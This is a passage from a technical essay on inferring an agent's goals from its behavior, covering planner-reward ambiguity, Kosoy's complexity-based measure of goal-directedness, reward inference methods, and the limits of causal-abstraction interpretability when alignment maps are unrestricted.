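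Whether a time penalty would exclude this program depends on which penalty we use. If the simulation took 10¹²⁰ steps, Kt would add only about 400 bits, which could easily be too little to exclude the program if a direct description of the person's policy needed millions of bits. KT or a realistic time limit would exclude the simulation, but neither would exclude the indifferent pair.

Kokotajlo claimed only that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't ruled out the sensible pair being the shortest. In fact, he suspected that a better theory of the brain would have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to decide which parts count as goals and which as limitations, and simplicity might not determine the answer.

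### Armstrong's reply about biases

Armstrong replied that the sensible pair determines both the policy π and a bias function b, which measures how far each choice falls short of the best one. So, apart from a constant, the sensible pair can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces both π and b. He compared this to adding a second, complicated image to a compressed file that already contains one. The file has to get larger unless there is a simple way to work out the second image from the first.

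Kokotajlo thought this assumed what it was supposed to prove. A standard identity in algorithmic information theory helps to locate the disagreement. Up to a constant,

K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π*)

Here π* is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the length of the shortest program that computes b when given π*. If π* already contains the sensible planner and reward, a short routine might pick them out and calculate the biases. The last term would then be small, and the sensible pair would be about as short as the policy. If π* is organized differently, the last term could be thousands of bits.

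So the disagreement is partly about how the shortest program for human behavior is organized, which nobody knows. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, but regarded the failure to find one as evidence that none exists. This evidence is rather weak, because nobody has a complete program for any person's behavior to search through.

The reversal result is harder to avoid. Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity couldn't distinguish a pair from its reversal, it would fail in every other field too, since any theory can include two changes that cancel out. But in most fields this does no harm. Two versions of a physical theory that differ only by a double negation make the same predictions, and predictions are usually what we want. The two accounts of Ann also predict the same lunches, but we want to know the reward itself so that we can help her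 get more of it.

Kokotajlo answered that besides making predictions, physicists ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a degenerate theory could get this wrong. For example, a theory whose laws just list all actual events would imply that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. This is a good reason not to judge physical theories only by the events they reproduce. But asking about other conditions can't distinguish the reversed pair from the sensible one in Ann's case, because her policy already covers every situation she could be in, and the two pairs agree in all of them.

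### Normative assumptions

Armstrong thought two bits of information could rule out the three degenerate pairs, so they didn't especially worry him. But other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place. Ruling those out would take more information, and by the end someone would have specified the sensible pair by hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for this extra information about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply it. People seem to share many such assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong thinks splitting behavior into goals and mistakes feels simple to us only because our minds already have the machinery for it. A program without that machinery would need a long description of it.

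Simplicity can still be useful once we make some of these assumptions. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We could explain each fact with a separate excuse, but it is simpler, and quite plausible, to suppose that the person mainly wants to look generous. In comparing these explanations, though, we assume that the person is trying to get what they want, which already rules out the reversed planner.

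One could also do without planners and judge a goal by how well the behavior achieves it, as the researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed.

### Reading the algorithm

Looking inside the person or artificial agent might supply some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident behavior that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

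An observer could tell the two goals apart by looking at her algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls when the chance is below one half, she seems to want to lose. But this works only if the variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability. Nobody has labeled the variables in a brain, so an observer would need another way to work out what they represent.

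Researchers have begun to look for such variables in artificial agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a search for goal-related representations inside language model agents. The search doesn't assume a particular form of reward. According to the paper, behavioral experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and that the experimenter can design new environments for it.

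*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more skeptical of both approaches, arguing that measures of goal-directedness aren't objective because they reflect how well a formal model fits a system. This is close to Armstrong's view that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose rather than a fact about the world. If that is right, the internal variables can make one interpretation more natural than another only once someone has chosen what "natural" means.

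### What newer methods assume

Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that, without further assumptions, no method can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behavior alone, even in principle. Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed this limit, but newer methods make progress by assuming part of the answer or getting it from another source.

If an agent's goal is known, its behavior can reveal its beliefs. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α and observes the value of α at which the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only when the variable is 1, treatment B can work only when it is 0, and the agent switches from B to A as α rises past 0.4. If the agent wants to cure patients, it must believe that A is 1.5 times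 as effective as B when each can work, because the two treatments must seem equally good to it at α = 0.4. An observer who wrongly assumed that the agent wanted to harm patients would infer very different beliefs from the same choices.

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt extends this method to larger models. Under certain conditions, an observer who knows an agent's goal and sees it make near-optimal choices across many such experiments can infer an approximate causal model of the relevant part of the environment. With less evidence, several models may fit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions the observer should then consider possible in new conditions.

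The more common approach is to assume that the person is planning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences. Both groups usually assume that people maximize their expected reward, apart from some variation that looks random to the observer. This can work very well. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, researchers fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers probably choose routes fairly sensibly, so the assumption suits them better than it would suit people making decisions about gambling or retirement savings.

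Other methods assume a particular kind of irrationality. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that people make mistakes because their memory is imperfect, and its method infers hidden features of each person from their behavior. But someone has to choose the memory model in advance, and the one used in the experiments is probably too simple to describe real people.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical work showing that an incorrect model of how people behave almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. In some settings with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

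A language model can also provide judgments about what counts as a mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this for a training method in which people choose the better of two responses and a reward model learns from their choices. The reward model assumes that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

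where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. If response 1 is better by 2 units, the probability is 88 percent with β = 1 but only 55 percent with β = 0.1. Most systems use the same β for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead had a language model estimate the chance that a choice reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered β when that chance was high, so that the choice had less influence on training.

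They tested the method on simulated choices that favored the biased answer three times out of four by default. Models trained with the adjustment preferred biased answers less often than models trained without it. The judge's assessment of what counts as a bias is a normative assumption, because it doesn't come from the choices themselves. For some types of bias, the judge also identified the wrong answer as the biased one. The team used 20 labeled examples of each type to find these cases and reverse the judge's sign, so even in this small setting they needed outside labels to tell a preference from its opposite.

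Schwarzer and colleagues accept that behavior alone isn't enough to infer rewards, so they train a neural network on examples of behavior labeled with the rewards behind them. The network learns to predict rewards directly from behavior, without an explicit model of the planner. In most experiments, it was trained on 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labeled with their rewards.

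This worked even when the demonstrations were very misleading. In one set, the robot arm reached for a point on the opposite side from the goal, much like a person with a reversed planner. The network learned this relationship from the labels and still inferred rewards that led to nearly optimal behavior. In a harder task, the arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching toward the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards.

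The method requires the same kind of behavior in training and in use. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where the true rewards are also known. An experimenter could assign people goals in simple tasks and record what they do. But to infer people's own goals from these records, the experimenter would have to assume that people pursue their own goals in the same way as assigned ones.

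## Kosoy's measure of goal-directed behavior

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal compares the complexity of a policy with the complexity of the goal the policy is supposed to serve, without using a planner. If the goal is simple to state, but every policy that achieves it equally well is complex, Kosoy counts the policy as strongly goal-directed.

### Why optimality is not enough

The simplest definition of a goal-directed policy, that it is optimal for some reward function and some beliefs about the world, fits every policy. The reward function can reward whatever the policy does, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. Beliefs can also make any policy optimal, because an agent that expects disaster after any other action has good reason to act as it does.

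A natural remedy is to require the goal and the beliefs to be much simpler than the policy. But this seemed impossible with description length alone, because "the optimal policy for goal U and beliefs ζ" is already a short description of the policy. If a program can find that optimal policy, then

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c

where c is the length of a general program for finding optimal policies. The policy can therefore never be more than c bits more complex than the goal and beliefs together.

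Kosoy's first answer was to count computation as well. Recognizing checkmate takes very little computation, but finding the moves that lead to it can take an enormous amount.

### The five costs

Kosoy describes a policy in two stages. First, a program P runs once and prints a Boolean circuit R. Then, at every time step, R takes the machine's current state and latest observation, and returns an action and a new state. For a trained AI system, the first stage corresponds to training and the second to using the result. The measure counts five quantities:

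- Description length is the length of P in bits.
- Computation time is the size of R.
- Computation space is the depth of R (its longest chain of gates) or the number of bits needed to store the machine's state, whichever is larger.
- Precomputation time is the number of steps P takes.
- Precomputation space is the memory P needs.

The total cost is

C = length + a log₂(computation time) + b(computation space) + c log₂(precomputation time) + d(precomputation space)

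The coefficients a, b, c and d are weights, and some can be zero. Because of the logarithms, searching through n bits adds about as much to the total as storing them in the program, as in Levin complexity. The space terms have no logarithm, so with a coefficient of one, a million bits of memory add as much as a million bits of program.

### The defining inequality

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

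C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

"At least as well" means that π′ has at least the same expected utility as π under the goal U and the beliefs ζ. C(U) is the cost of the goal, measured like the cost of a policy, since a program can also print the circuits that track events and assign rewards. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the beliefs are from a default prior ζ₀ that favors low-cost environments. It is zero if ζ equals ζ₀, and infinite if ζ gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under ζ₀.

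The score is therefore the complexity, in bits, of the simplest equally good policy minus that of the goal and beliefs. Because the score uses the simplest such policy, pointless complexity doesn't raise it. A million useless bits in a chess program add nothing to its score if the program plays equally well without them.

As an invented example, suppose a machine plays a small board game perfectly by searching every line of play. Space is free, and each doubling of either kind of time costs 5 bits. The reward program contains the rules and recognizes a win. It has 290 bits and prints a circuit of 2¹⁰ gates in 2¹⁰ steps, so it costs 290 + 50 + 50 = 390. The beliefs about the opponent cost 10. The search program needs those 300 bits of rules and beliefs plus 50 bits of search code, and prints a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates in 2⁴⁰ steps, which makes 350 + 200 + 200 = 750. If no cheaper policy plays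 as well, three possible goals score as follows:

| Goal | Cheapest policy that does as well | Cost of goal | Cost of beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do exactly what this policy does | 750 | 760 | 0 | −10 |
| Win | 750 | 390 | 10 | **350** |
| Lose | 30 | 390 | 10 | −370 |

The first goal contains a copy of the policy, so it is at least as complex as the policy and its score is about zero. The goal of winning scores 350 because playing well takes far more computation than recognizing a win. The goal of losing scores badly because a perfect player is very bad at losing, so a trivial policy that always tries the same move does at least as well.

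The weights also determine whether training counts. A 400-bit program could run the search for all 2²⁰ positions in advance, in 2⁶⁰ steps, and print a lookup table of 2²⁰ gates. The total is 800 (400 for the program, 100 for the gates and 300 for the steps), slightly more than for searching during play. If precomputation added nothing, the total would be 500 for the table and 550 for the search, so the table would be the policy with the lowest total and the score for winning would fall to 150.

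Unlike the simplicity measures for planner-reward pairs, this measure distinguishes a goal from its reversal, because it is based on the assumption that an agent is good at getting what it wants. This assumption is normative, though fairly mild. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) presents a rival measure without this assumption, based on how well a utility function predicts behavior. Under that measure, a policy that minimizes a utility function can count as just as goal-directed as one that maximizes it, although the paper describes a change of sign that would make the minimizing policy's score negative.

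However, the penalty for beliefs seems too small. Consider beliefs that put 0.1 percent of their weight on ζ₀ and 99.9 percent on a world that punishes any departure from a random lookup table. Their divergence from ζ₀ is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the table is. Only a policy that copies nearly all of the table would do as well as the table in that world, so the random table could get a very high score with a simple goal. Kosoy's later version avoids this by basing the penalty on a full description of the beliefs.

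### The correction

Kosoy soon noticed that the measure is also well defined without accounting for the computation a policy needs. The bound on K(π) applies only if a program can find the optimal policy, and for some beliefs, such as the Solomonoff prior, no program can. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's name for the ideal agent with this prior, can be described in one sentence, but no program can compute its policy. No computable policy does as well, so AIXI's score is infinite.

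In a 2023 article, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy developed this version into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = max over U and M of { min K(π′) − K(U, M) }

The minimum is again over the policies that do at least as well as π. M is a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior supplies the beliefs, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of the goal U and the machine M together. Strange beliefs now require a strange machine, which takes many bits to describe.

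*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists some basic properties of ADAM. A computable policy's score is at most the policy's complexity, up to a constant, so Kosoy reads the score as roughly how many of the policy's bits contribute to its agency. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores. Changing the reference machine changes a score by at most a constant. An older intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter lacks this stability. On some machines, the agent with the highest score on their measure repeats one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to an inescapable hell.

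Kosoy also considers a version that replaces the simplest equally good policy with the chance that a random policy does as well. The result depends on how the random policy is drawn. If all actions are equally likely, any particular series of a million yes-or-no choices has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). A reward for copying a 5,000-bit policy that makes those choices would then score about 995,000 bits. Kosoy instead draws policies from a Solomonoff prior, which removes this advantage by giving that policy a probability of about 2^(−5,000) or more.

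### What the computing costs still add

The version that doesn't count computation gives a low score to behavior produced by a short program, even if the program does a lot of computation. In the board game, the score for winning would be only 350 − 290 − 10 = 50 bits, the length of the search code. A harder game would give the same score if its rules took the same number of bits.

A reader of the 2023 article made a similar objection. Suppose a program approximates AIXI for some goal, and a parameter n controls how good the approximation is. A very short description can specify a very large n, so the program is only slightly longer than the goal. Its ADAM score would then be low, even though it pursues the goal almost perfectly. The argument is heuristic, but Kosoy agreed. She called the version that ignores computation a toy model and said a realistic one would have to count it.

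Even when the measure penalizes computation, scores stay low unless the penalties are large, because they grow only with the logarithm of the resources used. By Aaronson's estimate, perfect chess takes about 10⁶⁰ steps, or 200 doublings. With no penalty for space and a penalty of one bit per doubling for each kind of time, brute-force search would add only about 400 bits to those needed to describe the rules, the beliefs and the search code. No chess player could then score much more than 400 for the goal of winning, whatever its methods, because brute-force search would always be among the policies that do at least as well.

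Kosoy doubts that limiting the running time of programs is enough. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, methods such as the speed prior typically lead to agents that are computable but still far too slow. She hopes to find a more restricted language for describing the world, in which good plans are feasible to compute, and to base the complexity measure on that language.

### Can a policy cost more than its reward?

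When Kosoy first proposed the measure, one commenter doubted that any policy could get a high score, because a short wrapper turns any policy into a reward for following it. The policy's description can be at most slightly longer than this reward's, and any way to shorten the reward would also shorten the policy.

Kosoy replied that the argument applies only to rewards made with the wrapper. A policy scores high only if some other reward is much simpler than the policy. In the board game, we can read the policy directly from the copied reward, but we have to do the search to get it from the goal of winning.

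The reply works for hard problems but helps less with Ann's lunches. Suppose a reward of taste minus price has a complexity of 900 bits, and a policy that always picks the best dish has a complexity of 950. Ann sometimes makes mistakes, so that policy does better than she does. Her score for this goal is therefore at most 50, even if her actual policy has a complexity of 5,000 bits. A reward that copies all her choices scores about zero. The sensible goal scores only slightly higher because choosing a good lunch is hardly more difficult than stating what makes one good.

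### Do intelligent policies have unique goals?

Kosoy hoped that high scores would nearly determine an agent's goal. Suppose a policy gets a very high score for both goal U and another goal V. She conjectured that an agent that pursued V perfectly would then do almost as well by the standard of U as one that pursued U perfectly. For any allowed loss ε, there should be a score above which the loss is at most ε.

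A commenter objected that this wouldn't identify the goal, since two different goals can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that she mainly wanted to produce behavior that serves the unknown goal. For example, if someone's policy is the best possible with limited computing power, a machine with more power might pursue the same goal more successfully. She added that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, but that another version might work.

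The 2023 article conjectured a different version for ideal agents: if the same policy is AIXI for two computable goals, then near any possible history, each goal is a rescaled copy of the other plus a constant. This version is also false as stated. A reader asked whether one could change a goal slightly in situations far from the optimal policy. Kosoy agreed and gave the example of an action that the agent never takes. If we set the utility of everything that follows it to zero, the lowest possible value, the agent still avoids the action and its policy stays optimal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now marks the conjecture as false but leaves open whether a weaker one holds.

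This ambiguity matters to a helper that can do things the original agent would never do. Kosoy also points out that we can presumably infer an agent's goal precisely only when its score is close to infinite, but such an agent is already nearly optimal and needs no help. For agents with lower scores, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. She suggests giving the helper more computing power than the original agent, but has no proof that this is enough.

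### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, judge goal-directedness by comparing two kinds of explanation. A device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less rationally. Each kind has a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

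where M_g and M_d are the average probabilities that the agent explanations and device explanations give to the behavior. A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple either way. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to explain as an agent, even when it plays without looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

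If devices have a Solomonoff prior, the agent explanation can be shorter than the device explanation by at most a constant. An interpreter again sets this limit, because adding the code of a general planner, which turns any goal into actions, makes any agent into a device. In the board game, the goal takes 290 bits and the search program takes 350, so the agent explanation is 60 bits shorter however hard the game is.

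Under the speed prior, this lead grows with the difficulty of the game, because the device's computing time adds to its score while the agent explanation's planning time is not counted. Orseau and colleagues worry that everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest counting the goal's length twice. In the board game, whether this correction reverses the result depends on the speed prior. Under S_Kt, the device scores 350 + 40 = 390, so the agent explanation leads by 100 bits if the goal counts once and trails by 190 if it counts twice. Under S_Fast, the device scores 740, and the agent explanation leads by 160 even when the goal counts twice. The correction fits S_Fast better, since that prior also counts a device's length twice. Kosoy's measure needs no such correction because it scores goals and policies by the same rule.

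The experiments used much smaller sets of explanations. A triangle moved around a grid, and in an agent explanation it was trying to reach one of four colored balloons. A device explanation was a table of responses to the last move and the type of cell ahead. There are 4²⁴ deterministic tables of this kind, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Some paths fitted the agent explanations better, and others fitted the device explanations better. A triangle that switched goals could still count as an agent if it switched rarely. The experiments show that the comparison can work in a simple world, but they don't test the speed prior or its correction.

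### Goals as short descriptions

In a related account, a short description of a policy is a sign that the policy has a goal. The description of a typical lookup table gets longer as the environment grows, while "find the exit" describes a policy for a maze of any size. Given the map, a short program can specify a reward for reaching the exit, and a general learning algorithm can use that reward to find a route. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) similarly observes that optimal policies typically have regularities, such as reaching a goal state.

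But a short description isn't enough to make a policy goal-directed. A policy that always takes action A has an extremely short description, yet it does nothing to ensure it can keep taking A. One suggested fix is to count only goals about the outside world. Kosoy's measure excludes this policy without that fix, because a policy's score can't exceed its complexity, which is very low here.

It can also be unclear which description to use. A hypothetical chess system might have 50,000 bytes of training code, a billion-parameter network and a 100-byte program that recognizes checkmate. Since K ignores running time, the policy's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, even if training takes a year. Someone interested in what the system does during a game would probably look at the network instead. Kosoy's measure counts these separately, with the training code as description length, the training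 as precomputation and the network as computation.

### Measures that can run on a computer

Computing ADAM would require a search over all goals and all universal machines. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) therefore proposes a simpler measure, the ratio of how likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a random reward function to how likely it is to arise from choosing actions at random. A classifier trained on examples of both kinds of policy estimates this ratio. To favor simple goals, Xu and Rivera use sparse reward functions, which assign rewards to only a few of the possible moves between states.

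They tested this in 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The classifier could distinguish optimized policies from random ones to some extent. Its most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which optimized policies did less often. But it could not reliably distinguish policies optimized for sparse rewards, which represent simple goals, from those optimized for dense ones.

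Xu and Rivera had more success with language models. They trained some copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the error at one random token per text, and others on the error at every token. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But training on one token or on every token is only loosely analogous to sparse and dense rewards, and neither experiment penalizes a policy for the computation it needs.

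## Matching an algorithm to a neural network

Xu and Rivera's classifier used a language model's internal activity to identify how the model had learned, but it didn't show how the model computes its answers. To learn how a network computes, interpretability researchers often propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. The test relies on a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, much as Putnam relied on a map from the states of a rock. If the map can be as complicated as we like, almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm, so we have to decide how much the map's complexity counts against the explanation.

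### Swapping states between runs

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of objects. It should output yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. One algorithm computes L (whether the left pair matches) and R (whether the right pair matches), then checks whether L equals R.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a small network with hand-picked weights that follows this algorithm. The left pair is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the pair matches, and one is positive if it doesn't, so together they store L. Two more neurons store R in the same way.

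To check whether these neurons play the role of L, we run the network on two inputs, a source and a base. We record these neurons' values in the source run, then run the network on the base and overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values. Suppose both pairs match in the base but the left pair differs in the source. The swap then changes L from true to false, so the algorithm's answer changes from yes to no, and the network's should too.

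This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers say that the network implements it. In practice, they report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps in a test set for which the two answers agree.

In trained networks, single neurons or groups of neurons rarely correspond to variables this neatly. Researchers therefore add an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. They apply φ to the activations from both runs, copy the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base, and apply the inverse of φ to the result so the network can continue running.

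Distributed alignment search finds the map φ by training it until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The usual version allows only rotations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it as learning a low-rank orthogonal matrix, which picks out a few directions among the activations. A rotation was enough to find L and R in a network that had learned hierarchical equality, although no groups of neurons matched them directly.

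### How a map can do the work

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a second example, in which the matching goes wrong. A circuit computes the final answer A from all four inputs in a single step. It also computes L but never uses it. We can replace the coordinates (L, A) with (L, R), where R is true if L equals A. This map is invertible because L and R together determine A. If we copy a new L from another run and keep R, the inverse map sets A to whether the new L equals R. The answer then changes exactly as the algorithm predicts because the map compares L with R, even though L has no influence on A in the circuit itself.

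Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is very general. If φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
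- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with random weights meets the second condition with probability one.

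The proof constructs φ in two parts. For activations that occur in ordinary runs, φ makes each new coordinate a unique label for the whole input. This is possible because there are more than enough real numbers to label countably many inputs. The coordinate for L then determines L, but it also determines everything else about the input.

A swap produces a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run would produce, with one coordinate identifying the source and the others identifying the base. Together these determine the algorithm's output, so the inverse map can send the combination to activations that make the network produce the same output. Because uncountably many activations do this and there are only countably many combinations, each combination can have its own activations and φ stays invertible. The proof repeats this layer by layer, and the spare neurons carry information about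 earlier variables forward.

The network never has to compute L. It only has to preserve the input and produce whichever answer the map selects.

### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues first tested whether training could do so on hierarchical equality, with lists of four numbers as the objects. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task with more than 99 percent accuracy. They compared groups of neurons, rotations, and nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. They trained each rotation and nonlinear map on 1.28 million swaps and used 10,000 others for testing.

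With rotations, accuracy for L and R fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that L and R are harder to find there. This apparent difference disappeared with a ten-layer nonlinear map, because accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

The maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the rest later. Every kind of map scored about 50 percent on it. The nonlinear map could fit more than 99 percent of the swaps when it had only 1,000 to learn, but no more than 55 percent of the full training set. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to learn the very complicated function in their proof.

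The other main experiment used language models and a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, whether the giver is the person named first or second. The team tested four models with 31 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with published training snapshots. Only the two largest learned the task.

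Even so, the nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at all four sizes. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100 percent at every stage of training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect scores only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

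The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and these random networks don't. They can still score well because every test includes a swap, which lets the map determine the answer. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the team found no map that worked on the random 410-million-parameter model, but on the trained model nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well. So the map for the random model had probably learned something about particular names, much as a hard-coded program stores particular test answers.

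### The map as an uncharged interpreter

Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't depend on how complicated the map between the algorithm and the network is. The map can therefore do the computation without adding to the measured complexity of the explanation, just as a program can when we count the length of its interpreter but not of the program itself.

To compare the effects of different penalties, suppose that a network reproduces the 20-bit device and a researcher thinks it implements the direct algorithm. In one case, a rotation of 16 neurons reveals the algorithm's variables. Specifying this rotation takes 120 independent numbers, or 1,920 bits at 16 bits each. Each swap applies the rotation twice forwards and once in reverse, which takes 768 multiplications.

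The alternative is a degenerate map that runs the algorithm itself. For each set of activations, it tries all 2²⁰ inputs to find the one that produced them, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and selects activations that produce that answer. Suppose the map contains the 600-bit algorithm and 500 bits of other code, and each run of the network takes 1,000 steps. The map can call the network, so the network's weights don't add to the map's length. The figures are again invented.

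| Map | Length | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1,920 | 1,930 | **2,688** |
| Map that runs the algorithm | **1,100** | **1,131** | about 2.1 × 10⁹ |

The degenerate map is simpler if only length counts, because an algorithm can be much shorter than the list of numbers in a rotation. It is also simpler under Levin complexity, since the long search adds only 31 bits. The rotation is simpler under KT, and would also be simpler under a limit of a million steps.

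But the degenerate map is slow here only because it has to search for the input. If the activations contained a readable copy of the input, the map could skip the search and take little more than the algorithm's 1,000 steps. Its KT score would then be about 2,100, better than the rotation's. A limit below 1,000 steps would still exclude the map, because it couldn't run the algorithm in that time. Such a limit is in effect Aaronson's comparison of the translator's work with and without the system, which the rotation passes only narrowly.

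The same limit wouldn't work for hierarchical equality. Comparing two pairs of four-number objects takes about nine steps, while a single rotation of 16 coordinates takes 256 multiplications. If the map can read the objects easily, any time limit that allows the rotation also allows a map that does the comparisons itself. Aaronson's test had the same difficulty with calculators. Time penalties are most useful when the algorithm takes much longer than a reasonable map, but the standard test tasks are very easy.

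Limiting the size of a neural network map limits both its length and its running time. A network without loops uses each weight about once per pass, so a map with fewer weights is both shorter and faster, much as circuit size reflects both. In the language model experiment, a limit of one or two layers would have ruled out the perfect scores on random weights but still allowed perfect scores on the trained model. But Sutter and colleagues chose the sizes to see what would happen, and they know of no principled way to choose a size.

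### For and against linear maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. Rotations, for example, can't compare L with R, because no linear function computes whether two truth values are equal. A practical argument for this restriction is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can extract.

The best evidence for this restriction comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs does. One algorithm first checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and right pairs both match. Another first checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether either outer pair does. They trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second.

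In the layer where each network was trained to store the variables, the right algorithm scored almost perfectly with rotations. The wrong one scored about 75 percent in the first group of networks and 65 percent in the second. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both groups, so only the rotations, which are linear, distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one.

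However, some networks store variables nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that a vector's direction stores which symbol appeared while its order of magnitude stores the position. If we only allow linear maps, we could miss such a variable and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it, but if we allow unrestricted maps, we can find any structure we look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma.

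It is less clear how often this matters in large language models. Some of these models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but a rotation can still isolate the few dimensions that contain such a shape. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. This may be partly because most researchers have searched using linear methods.

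Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a language model with an extra neuron g that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. Another direction s controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Define new coordinates

u = g and w = s − kg

where k is a constant. If we copy u from the source and keep w from the base, then s becomes

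s_base + k(g_source − g_base)

With a large enough k, swapping a man for a woman changes the verb from singular to plural. Gender appears to control the verb's number only because the map connects them. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

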